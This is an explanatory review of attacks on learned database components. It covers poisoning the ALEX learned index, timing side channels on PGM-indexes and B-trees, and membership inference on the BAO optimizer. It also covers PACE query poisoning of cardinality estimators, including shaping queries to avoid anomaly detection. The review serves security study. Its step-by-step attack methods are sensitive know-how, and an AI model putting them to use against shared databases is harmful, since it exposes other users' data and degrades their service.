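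The experiments loaded 10 million keys and then sent 10 million requests. Insertions made up half of the requests in one workload and a tenth in the other. Between 5% and 20% of the insertions came from the attacker.

| Version of ALEX | Workload | Attacker | Throughput fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | Half insertions | White-box or gray-box | 31 to 1,641 |
| Patched | One-tenth insertions, YCSB | Black-box | up to 11 |
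| Original | Half insertions | Across the tests that finished | 2.1 to 8.8 |
| Original | One-tenth insertions, longitudes | Most damaging attack | up to 12 |

The figure of 1,641 also appears in the paper's abstract, without the caveat that it applies to a patched version of ALEX that Yang and colleagues created for the experiment. It is strong evidence against the patch, but it doesn't measure the risk to someone who runs ALEX as its designers released it. The factors of 2.1 to 12 are more relevant to that person, and they are still serious, because a database that normally uses a quarter of its capacity couldn't keep up if its throughput fell by a factor of eight.

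The original ALEX also ran out of memory during this attack on YCSB and the log-normal data, so Yang and colleagues could not measure its throughput on those datasets. Clustered keys can therefore exhaust memory even on log-normal data, where the attack by Schuster and colleagues failed. This is probably partly because an attacker with inside knowledge can aim at the largest node, while the points in the earlier attack were chosen blindly.

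Retraining counts support Yang and colleagues' explanation of the slowdown. On the longitudes dataset, the white-box and gray-box attacks caused far more retraining than normal use or the black-box attack. The black-box attack worked best on YCSB, where ALEX uses fewer and larger data nodes, so a randomly placed run of keys is more likely to land entirely in one of them.

A possible fix is to use more flexible models, such as polynomial curves, which could follow a dense run of keys more closely. Yang and colleagues warn that these would take longer to fit and evaluate, and that the extra work could outweigh the benefit. An attacker might also find keys that a curve fits badly, and each retraining would then take even more work.

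### How much do lookups slow down?

Yang and colleagues measured all requests together, including the insertions that cause the retraining, while Jue measured how much the damage affects other users' lookups afterwards. In the dynamic tests of the April 2026 study, Jue started with up to a million legitimate keys, inserted hostile keys in batches, and timed lookups of the legitimate keys after each batch. The hostile keys totaled at most 20% of the original number, so there were never more than 200,000.

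Like Yang and colleagues' attack, the white-box attack placed keys next to the longest full run in the largest data node. The black-box attack inserted random keys from the whole range. The slowdown reached 2.8 times. It rose in jumps as nodes split or retrained, and often levelled off.

This slowdown is smaller than the one Yang and colleagues found even on the original ALEX, but Jue's timings leave out insertions, so they don't include the time a user waits while ALEX copies a large node. Jue's indexes were also at least ten times smaller. The results are therefore compatible. An attack can make a busy index very slow while it restructures itself, and leave lookups two or three times slower afterwards.

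The slowdown was largest on log-normal keys and Wikipedia timestamps, and smallest on Facebook user IDs. Jue traced the difference to where the hostile keys landed in the sorted order. Suppose an index holds 99 keys between 1 and 1,000 and one key at 1,000,000. If hostile keys are chosen at random between 1 and 1,000,000, nearly all of them land between the two largest keys, so they affect only a small part of the index even though their values are widely spread. This is roughly what happened on the Facebook data. On the other two datasets, the hostile keys landed among most of the legitimate ones and caused restructuring throughout the index.

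An attacker would therefore concentrate keys in one place to crash ALEX, but spread them across the sorted order to slow down everyone. A defence that looks only for dense clusters could miss the spread-out keys. Jue did not test any defences.

### Are other learned indexes open to the same attack?

These experiments all targeted ALEX, and Jue cautions that researchers would have to repeat them on other indexes before drawing wider conclusions. At least one popular design, the PGM-index, appears to resist this kind of crash. According to Sato and colleagues, runs of adjacent keys barely increase its number of segments, because a single line can usually cover a whole run.

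The PGM-index starts a new segment wherever the current segment's line stops fitting the keys, so it doesn't have to halve a range repeatedly to isolate a cluster. ALEX does, and a single insertion can set off any number of splits. Designers of other indexes that divide the key range into equal parts should check whether a cluster of keys, or many copies of one key, can cause the same repeated splitting.

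## Can users learn about each other's data by timing their own lookups?

A user can also learn about other users' data from a shared index without harming it. The shape of an index fitted to everyone's keys depends on all of them and affects how long each lookup takes. Schuster and colleagues showed that lookup times in a PGM-index, which consists of straight-line segments, can reveal the distribution of other users' keys. The effect is tiny, and B-trees leak information too, so the added risk is harder to judge than for the attacks that crashed ALEX.

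### How other users' keys change a lookup

Suppose a PGM-index with an error limit (ε) of 1 holds the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and one user owns only key 39. A single segment covers all seven keys, so looking up 39 takes one prediction and one short search. Another user then adds 12 and 14. The index now needs two segments, plus a third above them that directs each lookup to the right one. Every lookup of 39 now takes a second prediction and a second search, although its owner has changed nothing.

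The owner of key 39 has read only their own row but learns from the delay that someone else has added keys that are hard to fit.

A B-tree gives away much less through lookups, because its height hardly depends on the values of the keys.

### The experiment on the PGM-index

Schuster and colleagues compared datasets whose keys came from a single normal distribution (a bell curve) with datasets whose keys came from a mixture of 50 normal distributions, which can bunch the keys into many clusters. The datasets had to be the same size because extra keys can slow any index, including a B-tree.

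Such a difference could matter commercially. Suppose several shops share an index on order times. A competitor might want to know whether another shop's orders form one broad peak, suggesting a steady season, or dozens of clusters, suggesting frequent short sales.

The attacker had 100 keys and timed lookups of only those keys. Schuster and colleagues used 50 repetitions, tried several values of ε, and ran the same test on a B-tree.

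In the first run, the B-tree's lookup times also differed between the two kinds of dataset. The learned model could not have caused that difference, so the run could not show how much of the PGM-index's leak came from machine learning. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test, rebuilding the index between queries. With ε at 64, PGM-index lookups took about 240 nanoseconds on one kind of dataset and about 194 on the other, according to the 2022 version of the study. The B-tree took about 185 nanoseconds on both.

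The remaining gap of 46 nanoseconds is good evidence that the learned index leaks information the B-tree doesn't. Sato and colleagues found results consistent with this on much larger indexes. Even before they poisoned the data, the PGM-index's lookup time varied between datasets of equal size, while the B+-tree's barely did.

### Algorithmic leakage and hardware leakage

The two runs separate two sources of leakage. Algorithmic leakage comes from the steps a program takes. If another user's keys cause an index to make an extra prediction, it makes that prediction on any machine. Hardware leakage comes from the machine itself, especially its caches, so two lookups with the same steps can take different times.

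Hardware leakage probably explains why the B-tree's times differed in the first run. Each lookup leaves part of the index in the processor's cache, which speeds up later lookups that use the same part. How much two lookups overlap depends on where their keys lie, in a B-tree as well as in a learned index. Rebuilding the index between queries stops one lookup from speeding up the next.

The two sources are hard to separate in practice. A single extra read from main memory could account for the whole 46-nanosecond gap. An index with more segments takes more steps to search and also fills more of the cache.

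Someone who controls the machine can observe hardware leakage much more directly than a user can. *HardIDX* (2017) describes a tree index that runs inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the system. An attacker can still see which 4-kilobyte pages of memory the index uses, and this can expose the structure of the tree. Timing the processor's cache could give finer but less reliable detail, so the index prevents this by making its memory accesses independent of the data. It contains no learned model, so the remaining leak is part of the baseline.

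### How much could an attacker learn?

The experiment distinguished between two distributions that the researchers had chosen in advance, and it did not recover any individual key. A real attacker would have to guess plausible distributions, build an index for each on similar hardware, and compare the lookup times. Many distributions could produce the same average lookup time, so an average of 240 nanoseconds might rule out one guess without confirming another.

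An attacker might learn more by comparing lookup times across different parts of the key range than from a single average. Slower lookups near one key than near another could show roughly where other users' keys are hard for the model to fit. However, the estimate for each part of the range would be based on fewer measurements.

Schuster and colleagues also took their nanosecond timings on a local machine, and a network adds far more delay. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023), in *RLS Side Channels*, cite earlier work in which the smallest measurable timing differences were about 150 nanoseconds over a local network and 10 to 50 microseconds over a wide area network. The gap in the PGM experiment is about a third of the local network figure and less than 1/200 of the wide area figure.

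Repeating the measurement helps, but slowly, because the random error in an average of *N* timings shrinks only with the square root of *N*. Dar and colleagues timed queries for a missing key in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, running in Amazon's cloud. The queries took 377 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 34. Suppose an attacker faces the same noise and wants to know whether the average lookup is 46 nanoseconds slower. If they put the dividing line halfway, 23 nanoseconds from each expected average, they need a random error of about 11.5 nanoseconds to be right about 98% of the time:

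*N* = (34,310 / 11.5)² ≈ 8.9 million

At 377 microseconds each, that many queries would take about an hour. This is feasible, but the calculation assumes that nothing else changes during that hour. The gap is only about one part in 8,000 of the total query time, so a slight change in the server's load could hide it. The attacker could track such changes by alternating the queries with requests that don't use the index, but this would take about four times as many requests in total.

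Repeating the same lookups may also shrink the timing gap, because it keeps the relevant parts of the index in the cache. The attacker can't rebuild the victim's index between queries, as the researchers did. The first run, in which the B-tree's times also differed, is therefore closer to what an attacker would see.

### Recovering keys from a B-tree

B-trees also leak information through the time insertions take. *The ND2DB attack* (Futoransky, Saura and Waissbein, 2007) used this leak to recover exact keys from MySQL. Its motivating example is an attacker who adds their own credit card numbers to a table to find other people's.

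The attack relies on the extra time a B-tree needs to split a full leaf. In tests, insertions that caused a split took 73 milliseconds on average and other insertions took 32.

Suppose a leaf can hold four keys and contains only the attacker's key 1. If the attacker inserts 2, 3, 4 and 5 in order, the leaf fills at 4 and splits at 5. If the leaf also contains another user's key 50, it fills at 3 and splits at 4. The attacker learns from the early split that the leaf contains a hidden key.

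The attacker can then find the hidden key with a kind of binary search. They insert a run of consecutive keys at some point in the range, and the number of insertions before a split shows whether the hidden key lies above or below that point. They repeat this with progressively smaller steps. Once the remaining interval is smaller than a leaf, they try every value in it until the database rejects one as a duplicate. With 500 keys per leaf, finding the key 3,020,581 takes about 6,000 insertions.

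A single slow insertion is weak evidence of a split, because disks and other programs also cause delays. Futoransky and colleagues therefore looked for several slow insertions spaced exactly one leaf apart. This method missed many splits but rarely reported a false one.

Nine of 11 attempts on tables of 1, 101 or 1,001 random 64-bit numbers recovered a key. Each success took between 12,592 and 15,723 insertions and about 9 to 11 minutes. Both failures were on tables with 1,001 keys.

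| | B-tree in MySQL | PGM-index |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker times | Insertions | Lookups of their own keys |
| Time difference | About 41 milliseconds | About 46 nanoseconds |
| What the attacker learns | An exact key | Which of two distributions the keys follow |
| Traces left behind | Thousands of extra records | None beyond ordinary reads |

The older attack reveals much more, and its time difference is almost 900,000 times as large. Part of that gap comes from the test conditions, since the MySQL times include disk writes on a 2007 computer, and Futoransky and colleagues note that faster disks make splits harder to detect. However, the PGM attacker doesn't have to keep inserting records, so limits on insertions wouldn't stop the leak.

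Learned indexes that accept new keys may be open to both kinds of attack. In ALEX, an insertion is slow when it forces an array to grow, so an attacker could perhaps estimate how many keys other users have stored in that array by counting insertions until one is slow. This is a conjecture based on ALEX's design and would need testing.

### Classic databases also leak through reads

A fair baseline includes attacks on classic systems by users who have only read permission. *Prefix Siphoning* (2023) describes an attack on stores that use a range filter, a compact summary of how the stored keys begin. An attacker can find the beginnings of real keys, and sometimes whole keys, by timing requests for keys that don't exist.

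Dar and colleagues attacked row-level security, a feature that lets customers share a table while hiding each customer's rows from the others. To save time, the database often uses its index to find matching rows before checking whether the user may see them. If no rows match, it has nothing to check and the query finishes sooner. In PostgreSQL, a query for a patient number that did not exist and a query for one that the user was not allowed to see both returned no rows, but the first took 377 microseconds on average and the second took 890.

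The researchers tested 100 random patient numbers every three minutes for 24 hours, while other machines put a varying load on the database. With ten queries per number, they correctly determined whether each number was in the table 99.77% of the time when querying from the same data centre zone and 99.63% from another zone. They based each decision on the fastest of the ten queries, since most interference slows a query down.

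Once attackers have found a patient this way, they can add a condition on age and use the delay to learn whether it is true. The leak was less clear in Microsoft's SQL Server, where lookups averaged 386 microseconds for missing numbers and 404 for hidden ones.

Rasin, Herbick and colleagues (2024), in *On Vulnerability of Access Control Restrictions to Timing Attacks*, are more sceptical. They loaded 148,654 salary records into PostgreSQL and ran four queries that each returned five rows but matched between 2 and 232 hidden ones. Only the query that matched 131 hidden rows was significantly slower than the one that matched 2. The query that matched 232 did not differ significantly from it. On their server, differences of up to 3 milliseconds were not statistically significant.

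The different results probably come from the test conditions. Rasin and colleagues restarted the database before each run to empty its cache, so each query had to read from disk, and disk read times vary a lot. Dar and colleagues repeated queries whose index data was already in memory. When Rasin and colleagues added a millisecond to each access check, the leak became obvious. Query times then ranged from 28 to 550 milliseconds, and in one case the researchers estimated 86 hidden rows when there were 79.

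Both studies concern the order in which a database does its work, so replacing the B-tree with a learned index wouldn't remove the leak. In such a database, the PGM leak would add little for an attacker who wants to know whether a particular record exists, because the access check already reveals that over a network. It could be more useful to an attacker who wants to know how the keys are distributed and would otherwise have to test many values one at a time.

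### Learned indexes in encrypted databases

A later paper, *Differentially Private Learned Indexes* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2024), presents a learned index designed to reveal less. It considers an encrypted database on a cloud company's machines. The attacker is the company, which follows the rules but watches which parts of the data the database reads. An ordinary index, learned or classic, would reveal the distribution of the data to the company, so encrypted databases often read every record for every query.

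Du and colleagues' design uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. They first tried adding noise while training the models, but concluded that the errors would be no smaller than in existing private indexes. Instead, they add random noise to the positions of the keys and then fit line segments to the noisy positions, so the segments never depend directly on the true positions. The noise causes a lookup to fetch some irrelevant records, but they prove that the number of these extra records grows only slowly with the number of keys.

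This guarantee protects individual records, while the PGM experiment revealed the distribution as a whole. The noise has to be small compared with the overall pattern, or the index would be useless. In the shop example, the noise could hide whether a particular order exists, but a competitor could probably still see that orders come in clusters.

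## Can an attacker tell which queries a database has run before?

A learned query optimizer can leak which queries other people have run because it depends on past queries, much as a learned index can leak information about stored data because its model depends on that data. Schuster and colleagues demonstrated this on BAO, an optimizer that adjusts its choices based on how long queries take. Their attacker timed a query once and could sometimes tell whether someone had run it before. The attack worked far better on some queries than on others, and it relied on assumptions that favour the attacker.

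### Execution plans

An execution plan is the set of steps a database follows to answer a query, arranged as a tree. The steps at the bottom read tables, and the steps above them combine, sort or count the rows.

Suppose a hospital wants a list of patients over 80 who take a certain drug. The database can read the whole patients table, or it can use an index on age. It then has to match patients with prescriptions, an operation called a join. A loop join takes the patients one at a time and looks up each one's prescriptions. A hash join loads one table into a hash table and checks each row of the other against it. A merge join sorts both tables by patient number and reads them side by side.

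A loop join is fast for a few patients and slow for many, so an optimizer that underestimates their number may wrongly choose it. The Join Order Benchmark is a set of 113 test queries about films. In *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) report that turning off loop joins in PostgreSQL made one of these queries three times faster and another almost 50 times slower. An optimizer therefore can't apply the same setting to every query.

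### How BAO chooses a plan

BAO, short for "Bandit optimizer", works on top of an existing optimizer and decides which of that optimizer's features to turn off for each query. Marcus and colleagues gave it 48 combinations of permitted joins and ways of reading tables, each called an "arm". The term comes from slot machines, because BAO, like a gambler choosing between machines, can find the best option only by trying them. The open-source version for PostgreSQL uses five arms by default, according to BAO's documentation.

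For each query, BAO goes through four steps:

1. The existing optimizer produces one plan for each arm.
2. BAO turns every step of each plan into numbers, including the type of operation, its estimated cost and the estimated number of rows. It can also include how much of each table is already in memory.
3. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
4. The database runs the plan with the lowest predicted time, and BAO records the plan and its actual running time.

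In most of their experiments, Marcus and colleagues retrained the network after every 100 queries, using records of the latest 2,000.

BAO uses Thompson sampling, which balances trying new query plans against using ones that already work well. Without it, BAO might keep choosing the plan it currently estimates to be fastest and never run another that is faster. At each retraining, BAO trains its network on a random sample of its records. The sample has as many entries as there are records, but a record can appear several times or not at all. The network's predictions therefore vary from one retraining to the next, and BAO sometimes runs a plan it would otherwise have passed over.

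### Why a query can run faster the second time

BAO sees the running time only of the plan it chose. Suppose a query has three possible plans:

| Arm | Actual time | Prediction before the query has run | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 seconds | 9 seconds | 27 seconds |
| B | 10 seconds | 11 seconds | 11 seconds |
| C | 12 seconds | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |

The first time a query runs, BAO picks plan A, which takes 30 seconds. After retraining, it picks plan B, and the same query takes 10 seconds. An attacker who knows that a new query of this kind takes 30 seconds can infer from the faster time that it has probably run before. The leak depends on BAO making mistakes on new queries, because if it had picked plan B the first time, the running time would not have changed.

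With enough training, BAO may make few such mistakes. Marcus and colleagues trained it on thousands of film queries, then tested it on 113 benchmark queries it had not seen. Only three ran slower than with PostgreSQL's own optimizer, each by less than three seconds, and BAO's choice was close to the best available on almost every query. Zinchenko and Iazov (2024), in *HERO*, are less optimistic about this kind of optimizer. The neural network they tested memorised its training data and made much larger errors on new queries.

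Schuster and colleagues first checked whether BAO's training affects running times in a way a user could notice. They divided 40 benchmark queries into two sets and compared running times with BAO on and off. The runs without BAO served as a baseline, in case one set contained faster queries. BAO ran queries faster if it had seen them before.

The baseline also matters because any database may answer a repeated query faster while the data is still in memory. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) demonstrates a related leak in Linux's ordinary file cache. By timing that cache, an attacker could learn some of what users and administrators did on a WordPress website with a MySQL database, despite the barriers that separate programs on a shared machine.

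However, Marcus and colleagues note that in databases used for large analyses, one query's effect on the cache tends to be short-lived, because later queries read so much other data. A record in BAO's training data lasts for the next 2,000 queries, which is four days in a database that handles 500 queries a day. BAO therefore adds risk partly because its record of a query lasts longer than the query's effect on the cache.

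### How the attack works

The attacker has a particular query, the target, and wants to know whether it is in BAO's training data. This attack, called membership inference, can confirm a guess but can't recover the text of an unknown query.

The attacker first times the target query under each arm, so that they can later tell from its running time which arm BAO picked. They then train BAO many times on sets of similar queries, with and without the target, and count how often it picks each arm in each case. Finally, they time the target once on the real database, work out which arm BAO picked, and compare that with the counts.

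Suppose the attacker finds these frequencies:

| Arm | Chosen when the target is in the training data | Chosen when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 40% |
| B | 71% | 58% |
| C | 25% | 2% |

If the target had an even chance of being in the training data, the probability that it was there is 25/27, or about 93%, when the running time matches C, and the probability that it was absent is 40/44, or about 91%, when the time matches A. The most common result is B, which gives the attacker little information. An attacker who draws conclusions only from A or C will usually be right but will often be unable to conclude anything.

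The first step is easy for some queries. BAO's documentation describes a test of 500 queries drawn at random from 40 samples. One sample query took between 10.8 and 290 seconds under BAO, a difference large enough to see over a slow network, whereas the timing gap in the PGM-index experiment was 46 nanoseconds. Another sample query took between 0.92 and 1.29 seconds, and ordinary changes in the server's load could hide a difference that small. According to the documentation, the samples deliberately include queries on which PostgreSQL does very badly, so large gaps may be less common elsewhere.

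### How often was the attacker right?

Schuster and colleagues tested 167 target queries, with training sets of 100 queries and 50 repetitions. They measured precision and recall. Precision is how often the attacker is right when concluding that a query has run. Recall is how often the attacker detects a query that has run. Both measures also apply to the conclusion that a query has not run.

| Attacker's conclusion | Targets with precision above 0.9 | Average recall |
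|---|---|---|
| The query has run | 25% (about 42 of 167) | 0.24 |
| The query has not run | 47% (about 78 of 167) | 0.15 |

For three-quarters of the targets, the attacker could not reach 90% precision when concluding that the query had run. If the average recall of 0.24 also applies to the other quarter, the attack would confidently detect only about 6% of past queries. But the preparation shows which queries leak, so an attacker with a list of interesting targets can test only the ones that do.

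The precision figures could be partly due to luck. They depend on finding the most revealing arm for each query, and an arm can look revealing by chance if the same runs are used to choose it and to measure its precision. Suppose the target is in the training data in half of 100 runs, and BAO picks a certain arm in only three. Even if the arm has nothing to do with the target, there is a one in four chance that all three runs fall in the same half. The arm would then appear to show with perfect precision whether the target was in the training data, with a recall of 0.06.

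Luck is a much weaker explanation for an arm that BAO picks more often. If BAO picks an unrelated arm 12 times, the chance that all 12 fall in the same half is about 1 in 4,300. Such an arm would have a recall of 0.24, which is the average for queries that had run. The leak is therefore probably real, but that average could combine a few arms that BAO picks often with many that it picks rarely. Researchers could settle this by choosing the arms on half of the runs and measuring precision on the other half.

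Precision also depends on how likely the guess was to be right beforehand. If the target is in the training data half the time, a precision of 0.9 means that the clue multiplies the odds by nine. The same clue raises a 10% chance of being right to only 50%, and a 1% chance to about 8%. The attack is therefore useful for checking a strong suspicion, but someone who tries hundreds of unlikely queries would get mostly false alarms.

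### Would it work on a busy database?

Each target made up at most about 1% of the training data in these tests. With Marcus and colleagues' setting of 2,000 records, a query that ran once would make up 0.05%. The network would also have many more examples to learn from, so it could more easily predict the target's running time correctly without having trained on that query. Both changes should weaken the attack. A new or rarely used database would be closer to the test conditions.

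Thompson sampling also hides some queries. With 100 records, the chance that a given record is missing from the random sample is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, and it is almost the same with 2,000. Under the published design, more than a third of retrained networks would therefore be trained without a query that ran once. If a query ran five times among the last 2,000, the chance that the sample misses every copy is less than 1%. Regular reports are therefore easier to detect than one-off queries, although one-off queries may be more sensitive.

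A positive result may also come from a different query. BAO records the type of each step, the estimated costs and row counts, and the table names, but not the values in a query's conditions. It would record a search for patients called Smith and a search for patients called Jones identically if the optimizer estimated the same number of patients for both. Zinchenko and Iazov found benchmark queries that shared a default plan even though they behaved very differently once some joins were turned off. One test workload used by Marcus and colleagues had 5,000 queries based on 25 templates, an average of 200 variants each. An attacker might be able to tell that someone had used a template, but identifying the variant would be much harder.

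### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker in the experiment knows the data and the arms. A user who can write arbitrary queries may not need a private copy of the data to measure the arms, because PostgreSQL lets users turn off loop joins and other features for their own session. That user would still need a realistic set of other people's queries to estimate how often BAO picks each arm.

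Timing the target query can also spoil the next test, because BAO records the attacker's run. After the next retraining, the attacker could mistake their own query for someone else's. Repeating the query before the retraining gives a more accurate running time but little new information about the training data, because the network hasn't changed. The attacker would have to wait for about 2,000 more queries to push their own out of BAO's records.

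According to the documentation for the open-source version of BAO, a user can turn off the recording of running times for a session while BAO continues to choose the plans. If the database's operator lets ordinary users change that setting, an attacker can test the same query after every retraining without adding to the training data.

An attacker may not need to time queries, because PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command shows the plan for a query without running it. With BAO enabled, it also prints BAO's recommended settings and predicted running time. In one example, BAO predicted 74 seconds for PostgreSQL's own plan and 15 seconds with loop joins turned off. An attacker could read BAO's choice directly, leave no record in the training data, and look for changes in the prediction too small to show up in a running time. Learned components are usually protected by being observable only indirectly,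 and this attack would remove much of that protection. Nobody seems to have tested it.

In a shorter paper, also titled *Bao*, Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2022) list as one of BAO's advantages that engineers can inspect its decisions with EXPLAIN to help find the cause of a slow query. An operator could keep that benefit by showing the extra lines in EXPLAIN's output only to administrators. The predictions also depend on what is in memory. In another example, the prediction for a simple count fell from 894 to 661 milliseconds after a user ran the query, although the plan was the same and the model had not been retrained. An attacker would have to distinguish such changes from the effects of training.

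### What a past query could reveal

Suppose a hospital suspects that one of its doctors is overprescribing a painkiller. An investigator runs a query that combines staff, prescriptions and deaths, three tables that nobody normally combines. The doctor has access to the same database for research and can guess what such a query would look like. If a test shows that the query has run, the doctor learns that an investigation has started and may have time to alter paper records or agree on a story with colleagues.

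BAO does not record the name of the doctor under investigation, but the query plan may still give some information about who it is. If this doctor has written 12,000 prescriptions and most others have written about 300, the optimizer may estimate far more rows for this doctor than for the rest.

The hospital's access rules could also disrupt the attack. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) explains that PostgreSQL can use an index before it applies row-level access rules only if the query's conditions have no visible side effects. Otherwise it must apply the access rules first, which often means reading the whole table. The investigator and the doctor could therefore get different plans for the same query, and BAO's experience with one plan would be less relevant to the other. If the doctor can reach the database only through an application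 with fixed forms, they can test only the queries that those forms produce, and they probably can't use EXPLAIN or change BAO's settings.

An attacker who wants the hospital's data rather than its queries has better options that don't involve machine learning. Espiritu and Cash extend Dar and colleagues' timing attack on PostgreSQL, which tests whether a hidden row contains a particular value. They test ranges instead of single values, so they can find a hidden number by binary search, which takes about 32 yes-or-no tests for a number with about four billion possible values. They then combine conditions on several columns to recover entire hidden rows.

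That attack works on the ordinary optimizer, so BAO adds little to the risk for stored data, but it does add to the risk for the privacy of queries. Espiritu and Cash's results are also a reason to take BAO's leak seriously, even though it gives only yes-or-no answers. For years, many people regarded tests like Dar and colleagues' as a minor problem because they too give only yes-or-no answers.

### Do newer optimizers leak past queries?

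The attack on BAO shows that a model trained on queries can reveal them to other users, but recent work on learned optimizers often treats queries as less sensitive than the data. *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (2025) trains a model on queries and their row counts instead of the tables. It argues that queries "typically raise fewer privacy concerns than direct data access" and that customers share them more readily with database vendors. This may be true of many customers. Zinchenko and Iazov treat query text as sensitive because its conditions may contain private information, so their optimizer works from plans instead.

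An optimizer that works from plans may still leak which queries it has seen. HERO, Zinchenko and Iazov's optimizer, replaces BAO's neural network with a store of past plans and how much faster each one became under different settings. When a new query arrives, HERO looks for a past query with the same structure and similar estimates. If it finds nothing close enough, it makes no prediction. An unusually fast run could therefore reveal that the store contains a similar query, and randomness would obscure this signal less than it does in BAO. But HERO groups queries that share a default plan, so the attacker might learn only that someone had run a query from that group.

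*Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) presents LimeQO, an optimizer for databases that run mostly the same queries repeatedly. LimeQO keeps a table of running times, with a row for each query and a column for each combination of settings, and estimates the missing times from the measured ones. It tests promising plans outside normal use, saves any that prove faster, and uses them when the query runs again. An attacker who knew a query's ordinary running time could look for a faster one as a sign that the database had run the query before. Because LimeQO checks plans before using them, this signal could be more consistent than BAO's, but it would be missing for any query whose original plan was already the best.

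These predictions are based on the designs of HERO and LimeQO, and researchers don't appear to have tested the attack on either. Recent attacks on query privacy have targeted other kinds of systems. *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025) trains classifiers to recognise a query's operations in a system that processes data as it arrives. When the attacker had trained on the same operations, one classifier correctly identified 118 of 123 samples of one operation. Accuracy fell when the attacker trained on their own or public queries and had to identify unfamiliar ones, but the attack still recovered many of the targets. A similar test on learned optimizers would show how well the attack works when the attacker doesn't know other users' queries in advance.

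## Can attackers mislead the models that plan and tune a database?

The attack on BAO revealed other users' queries without slowing those queries down. Attackers can also make an optimizer choose bad plans for other users, usually by misleading its cardinality estimator, which predicts how many rows each step of a plan will return. In published experiments, attacks on learned estimators made a set of queries take up to 20 times as long. But the attackers in those experiments knew a lot about other users' queries or could change a large part of a table. The experiments also did not include a classic estimator.

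### How one wrong estimate slows a query

A loop join does one lookup for each row it receives, so an optimizer that underestimates the number of rows may choose it when a hash join would be faster.

Suppose a shop wants a list of every item ordered by customers in one town. The town has 10,000 customers, each of whom has placed 20 orders, but the estimator predicts only 10 customers. The optimizer calculates that loop joins will need 10 lookups in the orders table and 200 in the items table, so it chooses them. The joins actually need 10,000 and 200,000. If hash joins would have taken as long as 5,000 lookups, the wrong estimate makes the query take 42 times as long.

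The error in the first step carries over to the second, and in a longer query it can grow at every step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on All Learned Cardinality Estimators*, show this for a query that joins five tables of a film database:

| Tables joined so far | Estimated rows | Actual rows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,130 | 1.97 million |
| 3 | 65 | 16.7 million |
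| 4 | 1 | 513 million |
| 5 | 1 | 9.54 billion |

Before the attack, the estimates were almost exact, the optimizer chose hash joins, and the query took 68 minutes. After the attack, the optimizer estimated about 1,200 lookups and chose loop joins for the last three steps. The database had to do about 531 million lookups, and the query took almost 27 hours.

Researchers usually measure an estimator's accuracy by its Q-error, which is the estimate divided by the true number or the true number divided by the estimate, whichever is larger. A perfect estimate has a Q-error of 1. The first estimate in the table has a Q-error of about 1,740.

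### Learning from queries or from data

Query-driven estimators learn from past queries and the number of rows each returned. Data-driven estimators learn from the tables, including how their columns relate. Hybrid estimators combine past queries with summaries or samples of the data.

Anyone whose queries enter the training set can try to poison a query-driven estimator. Those queries don't affect a data-driven estimator, so an attacker has to change the stored rows to poison it.

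### Poisoning an estimator with queries

*PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks query-driven estimators that keep learning from new queries. One of its motivating examples is an employee who is being dismissed and wants revenge but has permission only to read data.

The attacker knows the names of the tables and columns, but not what kind of model the estimator uses. They can run queries, count the results, and see the estimator's predictions through the EXPLAIN command. They can't falsify the row counts, because the database computes those itself. The attack relies on a neural network using the same parameters for all queries. When training adjusts these parameters to fit the attacker's queries, the estimates for other people's queries change too.

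PACE first builds a surrogate, which is a copy of the hidden estimator. It trains six types of model, compares their accuracy and speed with the target's on a set of test queries, and picks the most similar type. This method identified the right type 87.5% of the time. A wrong guess made the attack only 8.2% less effective on average, so hiding the type of model gives little protection. PACE then trains the surrogate on both the target's estimates and the true counts.

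Next, PACE trains a second neural network to generate hostile queries. This generator turns random numbers into a choice of tables and a range of values for each column. PACE updates a temporary copy of the surrogate on the resulting queries, measures the copy's error on a set of test queries, and adjusts the generator to increase that error. It repeats these steps until the error stops growing.

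The attack works well because PACE measures the error after the update. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler generator that searches for queries the surrogate already estimates badly. It was about half as effective, because a query that is hard to estimate may do little damage when the model trains on it.

### Avoiding detection

A database might exclude unusual-looking queries from training. PACE therefore trains another network to compress past queries and reconstruct them. This network reconstructs unfamiliar queries less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests that a query is abnormal. PACE adjusts the generator to avoid producing such queries.

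On a table of vehicle registrations, this made the hostile queries 72% less abnormal by Zhang and colleagues' measure, and the attack lost only 7.6% of its effect. They did not test whether a defender's detector would catch the queries. A detector could also use other signs, such as one account suddenly counting rows in hundreds of unrelated ranges.

### How much damage did PACE do?

Zhang and colleagues trained each estimator on 10,000 queries and then attacked it with 450. They tested five types of neural network by timing 20 queries that join several tables. The table gives the range of total times in seconds.

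| Database | Before the attack | After 450 random queries | After 450 queries from PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 528–608 | 528–632 | 1,160–4,656 |
| TPC-H (a standard business benchmark) | 62–65 | 62–69 | 247–576 |
| STATS (posts from a question-and-answer site) | 23–24 | 24–26 | 180–282 |

Random queries did almost no harm, so the damage came from the attacker's choice of queries. The slowdown ranged from 1.9 to 11.6 times and averaged about seven. The paper's abstract reports a tenfold slowdown, near the top of that range.

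In some tests, the attack barely affected a sixth estimator, a simple linear model. On the vehicle registration data, its 95th-percentile error rose only from 5.1 to 5.2, while one neural network's rose from 1.3 to 53. The linear model has too few parameters to fit the hostile queries closely. For the same reason, its error before the attack was about four times the neural network's, so an operator who chose it for safety would give up much of the benefit of a learned estimator.

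### What PACE needs in order to work

Zhang and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the term describes only what the attacker knows about the model. The attacker also needs examples of the queries they want to slow down to train the generator, and a sample of past queries to train the detector, although the paper's description of the attacker rules out access to the estimator's training queries. An employee might have a sample of past queries from their job, but a new customer of a cloud database probably would not.

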